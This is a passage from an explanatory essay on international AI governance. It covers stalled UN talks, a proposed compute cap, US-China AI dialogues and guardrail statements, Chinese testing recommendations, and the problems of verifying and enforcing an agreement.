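The UN's record on autonomous weapons suggests that negotiations could be slow. In November, countries agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord, without committing to binding rules. The physicist Max Tegmark complained that states had decided just to talk about the issue "for the 14th year" (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Campaigners said that most countries supported work towards a treaty, and accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

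A compute cap would be easier to achieve than a limit on armed drones in one respect, because far fewer countries can train the largest models than can build such drones. But those countries also have the most to lose from a cap, and no UN vote could force them to accept it.

Some other countries would also object to a system that let only the United States and China have advanced AI. President Macron of France called for stronger oversight at the UN in September, but he also said that every region should develop its own computing power and language models. Under MIRI's cap, France could not train a model to match those that the United States and China had already built.

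### The United States and China

President Trump has been the most important opponent of international limits. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that he told the assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He promised to encourage the technology rather than restrict it. A few days later, according to the Associated Press, he said the country was not going to be "putting on brakes".

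His officials were talking to China at the same time. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that week that the two countries had just held their first dialogue on AI. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

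The talks have been modest in scope. In September, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious AI incidents. According to VOA, the channel was not yet working in mid-November, and the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said the next talks would cover ways for the two sides to warn each other about safety problems and share methods for testing advanced AI.

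Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen later that week. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This red line concerns how people use AI, not how much compute is used to train it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

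Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI because the technology "may be too super". He gave no details or timetable. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win the AI race. In the same appearance, he urged American communities to accept more data centers.

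This is a change in what Trump is willing to say, but it does not show that he supports a cap. "Guardrails" could mean a working emergency channel, shared safety tests or limits on training, and only the first two have appeared in reports of the talks.

Chinese experts also seem to prefer limits based on capabilities. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists contributors from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Baidu and some foreign institutions. It defines the most advanced AI by what it can do, with no fixed threshold for training compute. For harms that would be hard to reverse, it recommends tests and capability thresholds before deployment. It also recommends that countries coordinate verification so that others can check and compare safety commitments. These recommendations suggest that an agreement on testing would be easier to reach than one on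 compute, though the report does not represent the Chinese government.

Its survey of 24 countries also shows that even testing would need a lot of preparation. Most had suitable institutions, but they were weaker at evaluation and at verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to accept their agreement. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures. An emergency channel and shared tests would fit that first stage. But AI chips keep spreading while governments build trust, which increases the number that inspectors might fail to find. Scher and colleagues think political will could appear if leaders came to understand the danger, and a serious accident might also create it. Negotiators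 would then benefit from having inspection methods ready, whatever limit they chose.

### Would the agreement survive domestic politics?

Even if Xi signed an agreement, Chinese companies might not obey it. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* would rely on national regulators with enough political independence to stop training runs and close companies. An online critique of the plan argues that this misjudges China, where regulators face pressure from the central government, local officials and the companies those officials support.

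Local governments could be a particular problem for enforcement, because they value the growth and prestige that AI companies bring. When China tried to reduce air pollution between 2013 and 2017, some local governments under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. This changed only after the central government sent its own inspection teams.

The critic would therefore rely less on independence and more on competence and outside checks. The model is China's civil nuclear industry, where IAEA inspectors work alongside Chinese agencies that belong to ministries led by the Communist Party. MIRI's draft, which would place foreign inspectors at monitored sites, is closer to this model than *A Narrow Path* is. Evidence from power stations and smog may not apply to AI, though. The strong central control that helps Beijing comply when it wants to would also help it hide an AI project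 of its own.

China's reasons to comply could also weaken over time, because a country that makes its own chips loses less by breaking an agreement than one that needs foreign chips. The critic suggests offering lasting benefits, such as access to markets and a share of the profits from any safe and very valuable AI that a member develops.

The United States would be an unreliable partner for different reasons. A formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, and a president can abandon a less formal agreement, as Trump did with the Iran deal in 2018. Chinese negotiators would have to consider whether a later president would keep the cap.
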